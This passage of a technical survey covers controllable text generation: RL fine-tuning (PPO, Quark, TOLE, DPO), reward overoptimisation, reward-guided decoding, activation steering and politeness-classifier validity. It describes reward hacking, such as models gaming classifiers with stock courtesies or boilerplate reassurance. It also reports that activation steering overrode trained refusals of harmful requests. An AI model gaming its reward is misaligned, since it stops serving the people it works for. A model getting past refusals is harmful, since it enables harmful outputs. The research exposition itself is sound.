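A program cannot compute π* directly, since Z is a sum over every possible text. Policy-gradient methods approach it by trial and error, comparing each sampled text's reward with the expected reward. If the expected reward was 0.6 and the text scores 0.9, training raises the probability of the text's tokens. If the text scores 0.3, training lowers it. The expected reward comes from a value function, a second network that estimates the finished text's reward from a prefix. FUDGE's classifier makes the same kind of estimate, which FUDGE uses to choose tokens.

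The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, so that a few lucky samples cannot wreck the model. The KL penalty applies to each token separately, while the reward comes only after the last token. If the tuned model gives a token twice the probability that the base model does, the penalty for that token is β · ln 2, or about 0.69β.

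### Quark: sorting instead of maximising

PPO needs the extra network and careful tuning. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method in *Quark*. It samples texts from the model, scores them and sorts them by score into equal-sized bands, five in the toxicity experiments. It puts a token naming the band in front of each text and trains the model on the texts with ordinary next-token prediction and a KL penalty. It then generates new texts using the top band's token, adds them to the pool, sorts again and repeats. After training, the user always generates with the top band's token. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, so a probability and its logarithm work equally well as the reward.

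Training on the lower bands helps keep the model's text fluent and varied. When Lu and colleagues trained on the top band alone, the toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The model apparently repeated a small stock of safe texts. Removing the KL penalty changed much less, giving a toxicity probability of 0.031 and a perplexity of 13.3.

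Quark, applied to GPT-2 Large, had a toxicity probability of 0.035 on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, compared with 0.128 for DExperts. On creative writing prompts, which were not used in training, the probability was 0.018 for Quark, 0.048 for PPO and 0.156 for DExperts. In the sentiment test, 47 percent of Quark's continuations of the hard negative prompts were positive, compared with 43 percent for PPO and 36 percent for DExperts.

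Perspective both supplied Quark's reward and scored the toxicity test, an advantage DExperts did not have. Human raters found a much smaller difference than Perspective did. Comparing pairs of texts, they called Quark's less toxic 14 percent of the time and DExperts' 10 percent. Between Quark and a GPT-2 given only further training on non-toxic web pages, they split evenly at 12 percent each, although Perspective put the toxicity probabilities at 0.035 and 0.360. A modest gap is to be expected, as in the DExperts trial, but the human ratings give little support to a tenfold difference.

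The perplexities also aren't directly comparable. Lu and colleagues list 12.5 for Quark and 32.4 for DExperts, but they copied the DExperts figure from Liu and colleagues. For unsteered GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues measured 25.5, while Lu and colleagues list 11.3. Relative to each paper's own baseline, perplexity rose by 10 percent with Quark, 26 percent with PPO and 27 percent with DExperts.

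### TOLE: a reward for every token

One score for a whole text says little about which words earned it. A review that praises the sushi and then complains about the service may get a middling score, and PPO has to work out from many samples which half to encourage. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, give each token its own reward, based on how much it changes the classifier's estimate:

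reward of x_i = σ( P(a | x_1 … x_i) − P(a | x_1 … x_{i−1}) )

If "great" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.5 to 0.9 and "bad" later lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4, the two words get rewards of 0.60 and 0.38. The method, TOLE, then sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise that mostly reorders rewards within a band. The noise is meant to stop the model from learning fine details of how the classifier scores text. In tests without the bands and noise, accuracy and variety both declined as training went on.

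Li and colleagues found that training the classifier on prefixes, as FUDGE does, made practically no difference, although in theory it should help because the classifier has to judge unfinished texts. On negative prompts, 69.1 percent of continuations were positive with the prefix-trained classifier and 69.4 percent with an ordinary one. Quark reached 47.3 percent in the same test. When several attributes are controlled at once, a small network learns how much weight to give each classifier at each token. In a test controlling sentiment, cuisine and tense in restaurant reviews, this raised accuracy on tense to 90 percent, from 71 percent with simple averaging.

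For toxicity, Li and colleagues retrained PPO and Quark themselves, and the results differ sharply from the earlier ones.

| Toxicity probability | Lu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts (copied from 2021) | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.130 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| TOLE | | 0.105 |

One difference between the two studies is the reward. Li and colleagues trained their own toxicity classifier on Jigsaw's comments and used Perspective only for the test. They do not say explicitly whether they also used their classifier as the reward for PPO and Quark. If they did, most of those methods' advantage over DExperts disappears when the reward and the test come from different classifiers. Differences in training could also explain the smaller advantage. A change in Perspective is a less likely cause, since Perspective's scores later went down. Human raters gave TOLE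 8.2 out of 10 for lack of toxicity and Quark 7.9.

Samples from the sentiment test show what a model learns from such a reward. Given the opening "Even Vladimir Lenin himself couldn't", a half-trained TOLE model continued with "We are blessed with great leaders in our country". Given "I'm not saying", it generated a promise to back the reader up and be at their side. Both continuations are positive but have little to do with their openings.

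### Preference pairs and DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a value function nor sampling during training. A program draws two continuations of a prompt in advance, and the classifier decides which is better. DPO rests on the formula for π*, rearranged to give the reward:

r(X) = β · ln[ π*(X) / P(X) ] + β · ln Z

Both texts continue the same prompt, so Z is the same and cancels from the difference between their rewards. Training can therefore fit the preferences directly. It minimises the following quantity, where W is the preferred text and L the other:

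−ln σ( β · ln[π(W)/P(W)] − β · ln[π(L)/P(L)] )

If the text with the higher classifier score always wins, a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 gets the same label as one scored 0.99 and 0.01. In the two-answer example, the second answer would win every time, and the loss would keep falling as that answer's probability approached 1, whatever the value of β. If the program instead draws the winner at random in proportion to the scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the second answer wins three times in four. At β = 1, the best fit then multiplies the base model's odds for the second answer by 3, which gives it a probability of 0.43, the same as conditioning.

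Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the replies of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

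### Why training finds the classifier's mistakes

Researchers call it overoptimisation when a score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Suppose a model gives feedback on students' essays, and its reward is the log-probability from a politeness classifier. Most of the base model's replies are plain comments, which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5, and many are considerate comments, which get 0.9. One in a thousand consists only of stock courtesies ("Thank you so much for sharing this. I truly appreciate your effort."). These replies get 0.999, because such phrases appeared almost only in polite training texts. Readers agree with the first two scores, but only 20 percent of them find the third kind of reply polite, since it ignores the essay.

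| | Plain | Considerate | Stock courtesies | Classifier's average | Readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| β = 1 | 0.564 | 0.434 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.984 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Down to β = 0.1, training does what the developers want, and the classifier's average score is a reliable indicator of the readers' average. At β = 0.01, the model writes almost nothing but stock courtesies, yet the classifier's average is higher than ever. Testing the classifier on the base model's own texts would probably have missed its mistake, since only one text in a thousand contains it. Conditioning, which corresponds to β = 1, offers some protection because no text can become more than 1/P(a) times as probable as before, or 1.6 times in this example.

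Anthropic saw something very similar when it trained a chatbot for *Constitutional AI* (2022) with a reward based on another model's judgements of which reply was less harmful. Over-trained versions added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative questions. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model called the idea false and harmful, then assured the user of their own worth and offered to listen. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that an over-trained model, when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, chose immortality, thanked the user, recommended talking to family, friends and professionals, and offered counselling resources. The paper suggests that this happened mainly because the data behind the reward contained nothing about helpfulness.

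Any one of these phrases might be kind in the right conversation, but the reward favours adding them everywhere, because a small gain on every reply raises the total score more than using them only where they fit. Training builds a classifier's other errors into the model's weights in the same way, including any tendency to score a dialect as rude.

### How much optimisation is too much?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

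The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and with u and v as constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n selection: d · (u − v · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (u − v · ln d)

With invented values of u = 1 and v = 0.2, the curve for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 drafts. Returning to the starting level would take 200 billion, so best-of-n is very unlikely to reach that point in practice. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the already altered model.

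Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger language models gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model as those of smaller ones.

Gao and colleagues also consider the simplest explanation, that the small model's score is the true quality plus random error. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real and half is error. That would explain why quality rises less than the score, but not why it declines, since a higher score would still mean higher quality. Quality can decline only if the errors are worse among unusual texts with high scores, as with the stock courtesies.

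The amount of preference data limits the useful gain very tightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among replies of random quality with the help of M comparisons. The gain is then roughly proportional to

√( min(ln M, K) )

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ ln M, further optimisation adds nothing. To double the greatest possible gain, ln M has to quadruple, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fit this curve well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), and on that curve a million comparisons would be enough. Either way, collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow remedy.

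### How far the remedies help

The obvious remedy is a larger β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance from the start but left the gold score at that distance unchanged. The penalty worked only by stopping training sooner, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes. But in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters and found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the replies, as judged by another language model. The two findings are consistent if the weaker penalty had let training run past the point where quality peaked. A developer still has to find that point, which the reward curve alone does not show.

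A KL penalty can also fail when the rewards for a few texts are far too high. Suppose the base model writes a text once in a billion times and the reward model gives it a reward of 1,000. Raising the text's probability to 1 percent adds 10 to the average reward but only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. A classifier's log-probability cannot cause this problem because it never exceeds zero.

Combining several reward models corrects some of their individual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of several sizes, using five versions of the underlying language model that differed only in their random starting point and data sample. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different versions disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with a single reward model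 beat the unoptimised model 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five reward models from different versions raised this to 90 percent.

Averaging the scores of five reward models cannot remove an error they all share. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of replies contained lists, both among those people preferred and among those they rejected. After training against all five reward models, the language model used lists in roughly half of its replies. Its Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for accuracy in summaries of news articles, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Politeness classifiers that learned from the same annotators would probably all overrate "thank you" too.

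Bounding the reward has produced larger improvements. Fu and colleagues subtract a reference reply's reward from the reply's own reward and pass the difference through a sigmoid. A difference of 2 becomes 0.88, a difference of 4 becomes 0.98, and anything beyond that adds almost nothing. After one pass through the training data, the judge preferred this model to its starting point 71 percent of the time, after correcting for length. The rate was 61 percent when training used a reward model with averaged weights, and 0.1 percent when it used the unmodified reward, which had ruined the model. Clipping the reward to a band around its running average also ended at zero, perhaps because the band rises with the rewards. A fixed ceiling therefore seems to matter. An attribute classifier's plain probability already has one, which may partly explain why PPO and Quark kept GPT-2 fluent.

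Wang and colleagues derive a stricter version for a reward that must lie between 0 and B. If the user's true preferences are known, it is best to give B to every reply above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. The KL divergence then stays within a bound proportional to B/β. In their political example, rewards of 0 and 3 raise the probability of the neutral reply to 69 percent. A threshold also resists gaming. In the essay example, if considerate replies and stock courtesies both pass, they earn the same reward and keep the base model's ratio of 299 to 1, however small β is. But a threshold that only the stock courtesies passed would make gaming worse, so the threshold has to be set using people's judgements of the replies.

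Researchers at Anthropic mostly changed the judgements behind the reward. They rewrote the judging model's principles so that it would not prefer accusatory or overreacting replies, and they used 16 principles instead of one. They also replaced yes-or-no labels with probabilities. When the judging model reasoned step by step, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. By their own informal assessment, the replies became better and more varied.

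## When is steering at decoding time better than fine-tuning or a plain instruction?

Fine-tuning on a reward fixes the control strength in the model's weights. Reward-guided decoding uses the same kind of reward while the model writes and leaves the weights alone. At each step, the program takes the base model's likeliest tokens and scores each one as

score(x_i) = ln P(x_i | prefix) + w · r(prefix, x_i)

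Here r is a reward for the text up to and including the candidate token, and w is the control strength. Adding w · r to each candidate's logit multiplies its original probability by exp(w · r), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If r is the logarithm of an attribute classifier's probability and w is 1, this method is FUDGE.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a score between 0 and 1 as the reward, without taking its logarithm, so the steering depends on the difference between two candidates' scores, not their ratio. At w = 50, a candidate scored 0.99 gains a factor of 7.4 over one scored 0.95, as does a candidate scored 0.05 over one scored 0.01. FUDGE's factors for these pairs are 1.04 and 5. Like DExperts, the method therefore keeps pushing text that already has the attribute further toward it.

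Its main advance is speed. The reward model is the smallest GPT-2, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. It processes text strictly from left to right, so adding a token never changes the results for earlier tokens, and the program can store and reuse them. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 20 steps therefore requires processing 400 tokens, whereas starting over for every candidate would require 4,200, even before counting the prompt.

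Deng and Raffel give every prefix in the training data the label of the whole text, as in FUDGE, but they weight later prefixes more heavily. In a five-token text, the last prefix counts five times as much as the first. For toxicity, they trained on two million comments that people had rated.

They then steered GPT-2 Large on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts test and rescored the older decoding methods with Perspective in mid-2023.

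| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.257 | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 0.055 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.021 | 32.4 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, w = 50 | 0.014 | 13.1 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, w = 100 | 0.005 | 13.7 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, w = 300 | 0.001 | 20.0 |

With scores from the same date, the new method at w = 50 produces toxic text for a third fewer prompts than DExperts. Using DExperts' 2021 figure of 0.128 would make it seem to do so for only a ninth as many. The perplexities for GeDi and DExperts still date from 2021, so they are not comparable with the others. The new method's fluency also comes partly from choosing among only 20 candidates at each step. With 50 candidates and w = 50, perplexity was 17.6.

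The reward model needs about 3.4 billion arithmetic operations per token, whatever the size of the base model. Decoding therefore takes 3.4 times as much computation for GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times as much for LLaMA 65B. Running time can increase much more than the operation count. PPLM uses 4 times as many operations as unsteered decoding, but Liu and colleagues found that it took about 270 times as long.

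Steering was also weaker on the larger model. At w = 100, LLaMA 65B's toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081, while GPT-2 Large's fell to 0.005. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from GPT-2, which the reward model then misjudges. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

### Scoring an unfinished text

ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the training on prefixes. It applies an ordinary reward model, trained on finished replies, to each unfinished one. The reward model therefore scores a fragment as if it were the whole reply. Suppose a language model is about to give feedback on an essay and has two equally likely ways to begin.

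| Opening | Politeness score of the fragment | Share of continuations that end up polite |
|---|---|---|
| "With all due respect," | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "To be frank," | 0.4 | 0.7 |

"With all due respect" contains only respectful words, but people mostly use it to introduce something disrespectful. At w = 5, using the fragment scores as the reward favours "With all due respect" by 7.4 to 1, while using the shares in the last column favours "To be frank" by the same margin.

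Those shares are the output of a value function, which estimates the average reward of the finished texts the base model would write from a given prefix. If the reward is 1 for a text with the attribute and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. FUDGE's prefix classifier estimates this probability, so it is a value function for a yes-or-no reward. Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) trains a value function for rewards in general and uses it in the scoring rule above.

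That rule is only approximate, even with a perfect value function. The KL-regularised optimum from the previous section weights each finished text by exp(w · r), with w = 1/β, so the correct factor for a token is the average of exp(w · r) over its continuations. The rule instead uses exp(w · V), where V is the average reward over those continuations. For a yes-or-no reward, the correct factor is 1 − V + V · e^w. If two candidates have values of 0.8 and 0.2 and w is 10, the correct factors differ by 4 to 1, but the rule's factors differ by 403 to 1. A large w therefore steers the text much more strongly at decoding time than the same w would in training.

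*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model without instruction training. A separate reward model rated the replies, where higher is better. On 100 general requests, the average rating was 1.81 without steering, −9.57 with ARGS and 3.13 with a value model. On 100 harmful requests, where a good reply is a safe one, the averages were −6.47, −3.51 and 12.99 respectively. ARGS therefore made replies somewhat safer but much less helpful, while the value model improved both safety and helpfulness.

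That value model learned in the usual way, by predicting the finished text's reward from every prefix. Hu and colleagues found that its predictions barely changed from one token to the next, so they gave little guidance on which token to choose. They relaxed the training so that only the average prediction over a text has to match its reward, which raised the two results to 5.53 and 16.25. The improvement is hard to explain in theory because the new condition no longer requires any single prediction to be an expected reward. If the reward is 0.5, for example, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 satisfy the condition as well as two predictions of 0.5 do. The judge in these tests belongs to the same series of reward models as the one that supplied the training signal, so the two may share some errors.

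Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, found the same order on Llama-3.2-3B, with their own version of Controlled Decoding ahead of ARGS. But both methods' replies got lower helpfulness scores from reward models than the unsteered model's replies did. A value function improves token-by-token steering but doesn't reliably preserve the quality of the replies.

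### Steering only some of the tokens

Many tokens leave nothing to steer. After "thank you very", the next word is almost certainly "much". Hu and colleagues therefore consult the value model only where the base model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution:

H = −Σ_v P(v) · ln P(v)

Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.20, and probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 give 1.01. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks. Steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens usually gave better replies than steering all of them. At 20 percent, the results matched best-of-n selection with eight drafts while using about a quarter of the computation. Choosing the tokens at random did worse, so the benefit does not come just from steering fewer tokens. This agrees with the findings of Shin et al. and Gu et al. on fixed control strength.

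With 20 to 40 percent of tokens steered, Qwen3 models without instruction training matched the official instruction-trained versions on most of the tests. Llama 3 models did so only on safety, apparently because the versions without instruction training wrote less fluently. Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens need steering, because a model can write a curt reply with low entropy, and this method would not correct it.

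A simpler approach is to use more samples at the beginning of the text. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, have the model write in blocks, sample several versions of each block and keep the one with the highest reward. For a four-block text they might sample 6, 3, 2 and 1 versions instead of 3 each time. They tested eight models on writing positive film reviews. On average, GPT-4.1 preferred the steered review to an unsteered one 86 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for best-of-n selection on the same budget. For three of the eight models the gain was about two points or less. Hu and colleagues found that favouring early tokens worked fairly well for refusing harmful requests, where the first words often determine whether the model refuses, but less well for general helpfulness.

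### Limiting a second quality

Developers often want to raise one quality without letting another get worse. They can subtract a penalty from the reward, giving r − λ · c, where c measures the harm in a text, but then they have to choose the weight λ. Chittepu and colleagues calculate λ from a limit on the average harm.

Suppose a base model writes two replies equally often. The first has a reward of 2 and a harm of 1, and the second has a reward of 1 and a harm of −1. With no penalty and β = 1, the optimum gives the first reply 73 percent of the probability, and the average harm is 0.46. If the limit on average harm is 0, the right λ is 0.5. Both replies then have a net reward of 1.5, so each gets half the probability and the average harm is 0. For a real model, Chittepu and colleagues sample 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts and search for the λ that meets the limit. The search is quick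 because raising λ never raises the average harm.

The resulting λ also shows how much must be given up to meet a stricter limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, lowering the limit from −4 to −4.5 raised λ from 0.6 to 17.4, and no λ could achieve −5. The limit applies to the average, so a few replies can still be very harmful. The calculation is valid only for choosing among finished replies, and is a rule of thumb for token-by-token steering.

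Best-of-20 selection with the calculated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the decoding methods when reward models judged the results, but changing λ made hardly any difference when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Chittepu and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the two qualities were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the reward models), which suggests that it was rating general quality. That may be right, but then the evidence for the method comes from automatic scores of the kind it optimises. Fine-tuning with the same sort of limit scored higher than every decoding method with both kinds of judge.

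### Decoding or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also tends to produce more of the target attribute for the same loss of fluency. Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large toward positive sentiment on the hard negative prompts from the DExperts test.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43 percent | 15.2 |
| Quark | 47 percent | 14.5 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, 20 candidates, w = 20 | 35 percent | 14.6 |
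| Reward-Augmented Decoding, 50 candidates, w = 60 | 64 percent | 39.2 |

At a perplexity of about 15, both fine-tuned models, PPO and Quark, scored higher than decoding. Decoding could overtake them, but its text became less fluent. With 20 candidates and w = 40, it reached 48 percent at a perplexity of 19.2. At 64 percent, perplexity was 39.2. PPO and Quark had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on rewards from the same classifier that scored the test.

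For politeness, the only direct comparison here is of activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the hidden states as a long list of features, few of them active at once. While the smallest GPT-2 wrote, they amplified the features that were active more often in polite texts than in impolite ones. After impolite openings, 5.0 percent of the unsteered model's continuations were polite, compared with 10.3 percent with gentle steering, 19.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 26.6 percent with strong steering. But strong steering had a perplexity of 34.8, compared with 15.9 for full fine-tuning.

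When the goal was impoliteness instead, strong steering raised the share of impolite continuations from 4.8 to 52.4 percent, while fine-tuning reached only 8.1 percent. This model was evidently much easier to make rude than polite. Even with the best method, almost three quarters of the continuations after impolite openings were not polite. A language model judged all the texts.

The case for decoding is mostly practical.

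| | Cost per token | Access needed | To change the strength | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-guided decoding | 1.03 to 3.4 times | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Change w | Set w to 0 |
| Fine-tuning | Unchanged | The weights, or a provider's training service | Usually train again | Go back to the old weights |
| Activation steering | Almost unchanged | Hidden states | Change a multiplier | Set it to 0 |
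| Instruction | A slightly longer prompt | The prompt | Reword it | Delete it |

A tutoring service could use one model for all its pupils and give each a different steering weight w, higher for those who are easily discouraged and zero for those who prefer blunt comments. With fine-tuning, it would need to train several versions of the model or train one model to produce several levels of the attribute. Fine-tuning makes more sense when everybody should get the same behaviour, because the same training then serves every text the model writes.

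However, the same w = 100 had very different effects on GPT-2 Large and LLaMA 65B, so developers have to find suitable values again for each model. Chen and colleagues also warn that increasing the strength may not change behaviour proportionally, or even always in the same direction. Steering at decoding time can also cause overoptimisation. At w = 500, LLaMA 65B's toxicity probability fell to 0.019, but its perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6 and its vocabulary became noticeably more repetitive.

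### Is an instruction enough?

Early steering methods were designed for models that could not follow instructions. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) found that steering still helps such models. They tested versions of Llama that had no instruction training. Their method needs no second model. It measures how much more often each token appears in polite requests than in other requests, with a correction for rare tokens. At each step, it takes the 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 most typical of polite text, which multiplies their odds against the other 50 by 4.5.

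GPT-4o then judged whether each text had the intended level of politeness (polite, neutral or impolite). With Llama 3.1 8B, the word counts produced the intended level 77 percent of the time, DExperts 69 percent and an instruction 57 percent. Perplexity was highest for the word counts, at 25.9, against 15.6 for DExperts and 18.6 for the instruction. Fixed word scores work surprisingly well for a quality that depends on context. GPT-4o may judge politeness largely by vocabulary, or a model that has written one polite phrase may continue in the same way. An and colleagues had people check their results for reading level but not for politeness.

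The results differ for models trained to follow instructions. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested nine such models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The instruction was a short request added to the question, such as to respond "formally, using precise and professional language". For activation steering, they took the average difference between the hidden states for texts with and without an attribute, and added a multiple of it at every layer. The multiple is fixed in the constant version, while in the gated version a small trained function sets it from the current hidden state.

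Most of the scores below combine how well a reply shows the attribute with how well it answers the question, but the two toxicity scores measure only the attribute. All scores are out of 100 and averaged over the nine models.

| Attribute | Instruction | Constant steering | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
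| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Non-toxic | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Toxic | 15.4 | 20.6 | 61.0 |

Asking such a model for a formal reply is enough to get one. Steering cannot add much to a score of 99.2, and it made the results for humour worse. Formality may be an easy test, since assistants tend to write rather formally without being asked. Informality is a better test of control, and the instruction often failed to produce it. Among the three Qwen 2.5 models, the score for an informal reply fell with model size, from 52.9 at 3 billion parameters to 47.5 at 7 billion and 28.6 at 14 billion. Constant steering raised the largest model's score to 68.2 but reduced the score of another model, Aya Expanse 8B, from 22.7 to 0.

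The way replies were scored may explain some of this failure. The judging model had to rate how "formal and polite" a reply was on a single scale, with informal text at the bottom. A relaxed but courteous reply, which most people would want from a casual assistant, could therefore lose marks for its courtesy.

Instructions also fail when developers have trained a model to refuse. Models instructed to comply with harmful requests scored 8.4, but gated steering raised this to 90.5. Across all 23 attributes and languages in the test, gated steering scored 84.1 and instructions scored 80.3, but gated steering leads only because of such cases. Without toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, instructions would lead 86.8 to 84.8.

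Combining demands is harder for every method. When Gurgurov and colleagues combined a target language with a target behaviour, instructions averaged 72.4 and constant steering 49.6. Gates trained jointly for each pair averaged 82.5, although including harmful behaviours again favours the gates. Steering toward two attributes also lowered accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests. Two Llama models answered 70.7 percent of questions correctly without steering, 63.9 percent with jointly trained gates and 41.6 percent with two constant directions.

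## What does a classifier measure when the target is a social quality?

The methods described so far all treat a classifier's score as a measure of the quality it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which the score does measure that quality. Hartmann and colleagues, following social science practice, divide measurement into two steps. Researchers first turn a loose idea into an explicit definition, then build an instrument to measure what they defined. For an attribute classifier, building the instrument means choosing texts, having people label them, combining the labels and training a model. Topic labels can also go wrong at each step, but somebody can usually find the mistake by rereading the text.

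### From an idea to a label

Unclear definitions cause annotators to disagree, apart from any differences in taste. In *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts* (2021), two annotators sorted 150 blog comments into neutral, appropriate, polite and impolite. At first they agreed on only half, mainly because the four categories confused them.

A theory can make the categories clearer. *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024) labels sentences by what they do to "face", roughly a person's public standing and freedom from imposition. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An earlier corpus based on the same theory labelled compliments as a form of agreement, but this one labels them as impositions, because "you have a lovely smile" can be unwelcome from the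 wrong person. Annotators can therefore reach a high kappa by applying the same rule, even if that rule doesn't capture politeness.

The choice of texts limits what a classifier can learn. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known English politeness corpus, which has about 11,000 requests from Wikipedia's editors and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Every request has exactly two sentences, and the second is a question. Requests impose on people, so they are full of politeness, but they contain little evidence of how to decline an invitation or criticise an essay. Even a change of website lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on Wikipedia requests was right 83.8 percent of the time on Wikipedia and 67.5 percent on Stack Exchange, where people were right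 80.9 percent of the time.

Five raters, all living in the United States, judged each request as if a co-worker had emailed it. This framing specified the relationship between sender and recipient, which the wording alone often leaves unclear. The classifier therefore learned what US residents consider polite between co-workers, and a developer who uses it for a tutoring service is assuming that the same standard applies there.

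Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited raters who matched the US population in sex, age and race. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.43 for the politeness of office emails and 0.29 for the offensiveness of Reddit comments. On five-point scales, and with other traits held constant, Black participants rated the same emails 0.13 points more polite than White participants, and the same comments 0.29 points more offensive. Graduates rated the emails about 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high-school education. These gaps are too small to explain most of the disagreement, which must be between individuals of similar background.

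The raters also answered reading-comprehension questions by highlighting words in a passage. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which the raters' answers did not match the official ones and found that at least one rater was right every time, and the official answer was right in only 12 cases. They could check these answers against the passage, but if one reader rates an email 2 for politeness and another rates it 4, there is no passage that shows which of them is wrong.

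Politeness ratings are not arbitrary, however. In the English corpus, different raters' scores agreed clearly more than shuffled scores would, and *TyDiP* (2022), which collected rated requests in nine languages, found the same.

### What a majority label discards

Researchers usually reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote or averaging. This can lose information when disagreement is more than random error. As evidence that it can be, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites findings from a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings.

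A majority vote also makes contested texts look less contested. The table shows the probability that a text gets the label "polite", which is the score a well-trained classifier would learn to return.

| Readers who find the text polite | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 40 percent | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

With labels from single raters, FUDGE would favour the first text by a factor of 1.5. The factor rises to 2.2 when each label is the majority vote of five raters, and to more than 40 with 101 raters. Adding raters therefore has the same effect as increasing the control strength, and the effect is strongest where readers are most divided.

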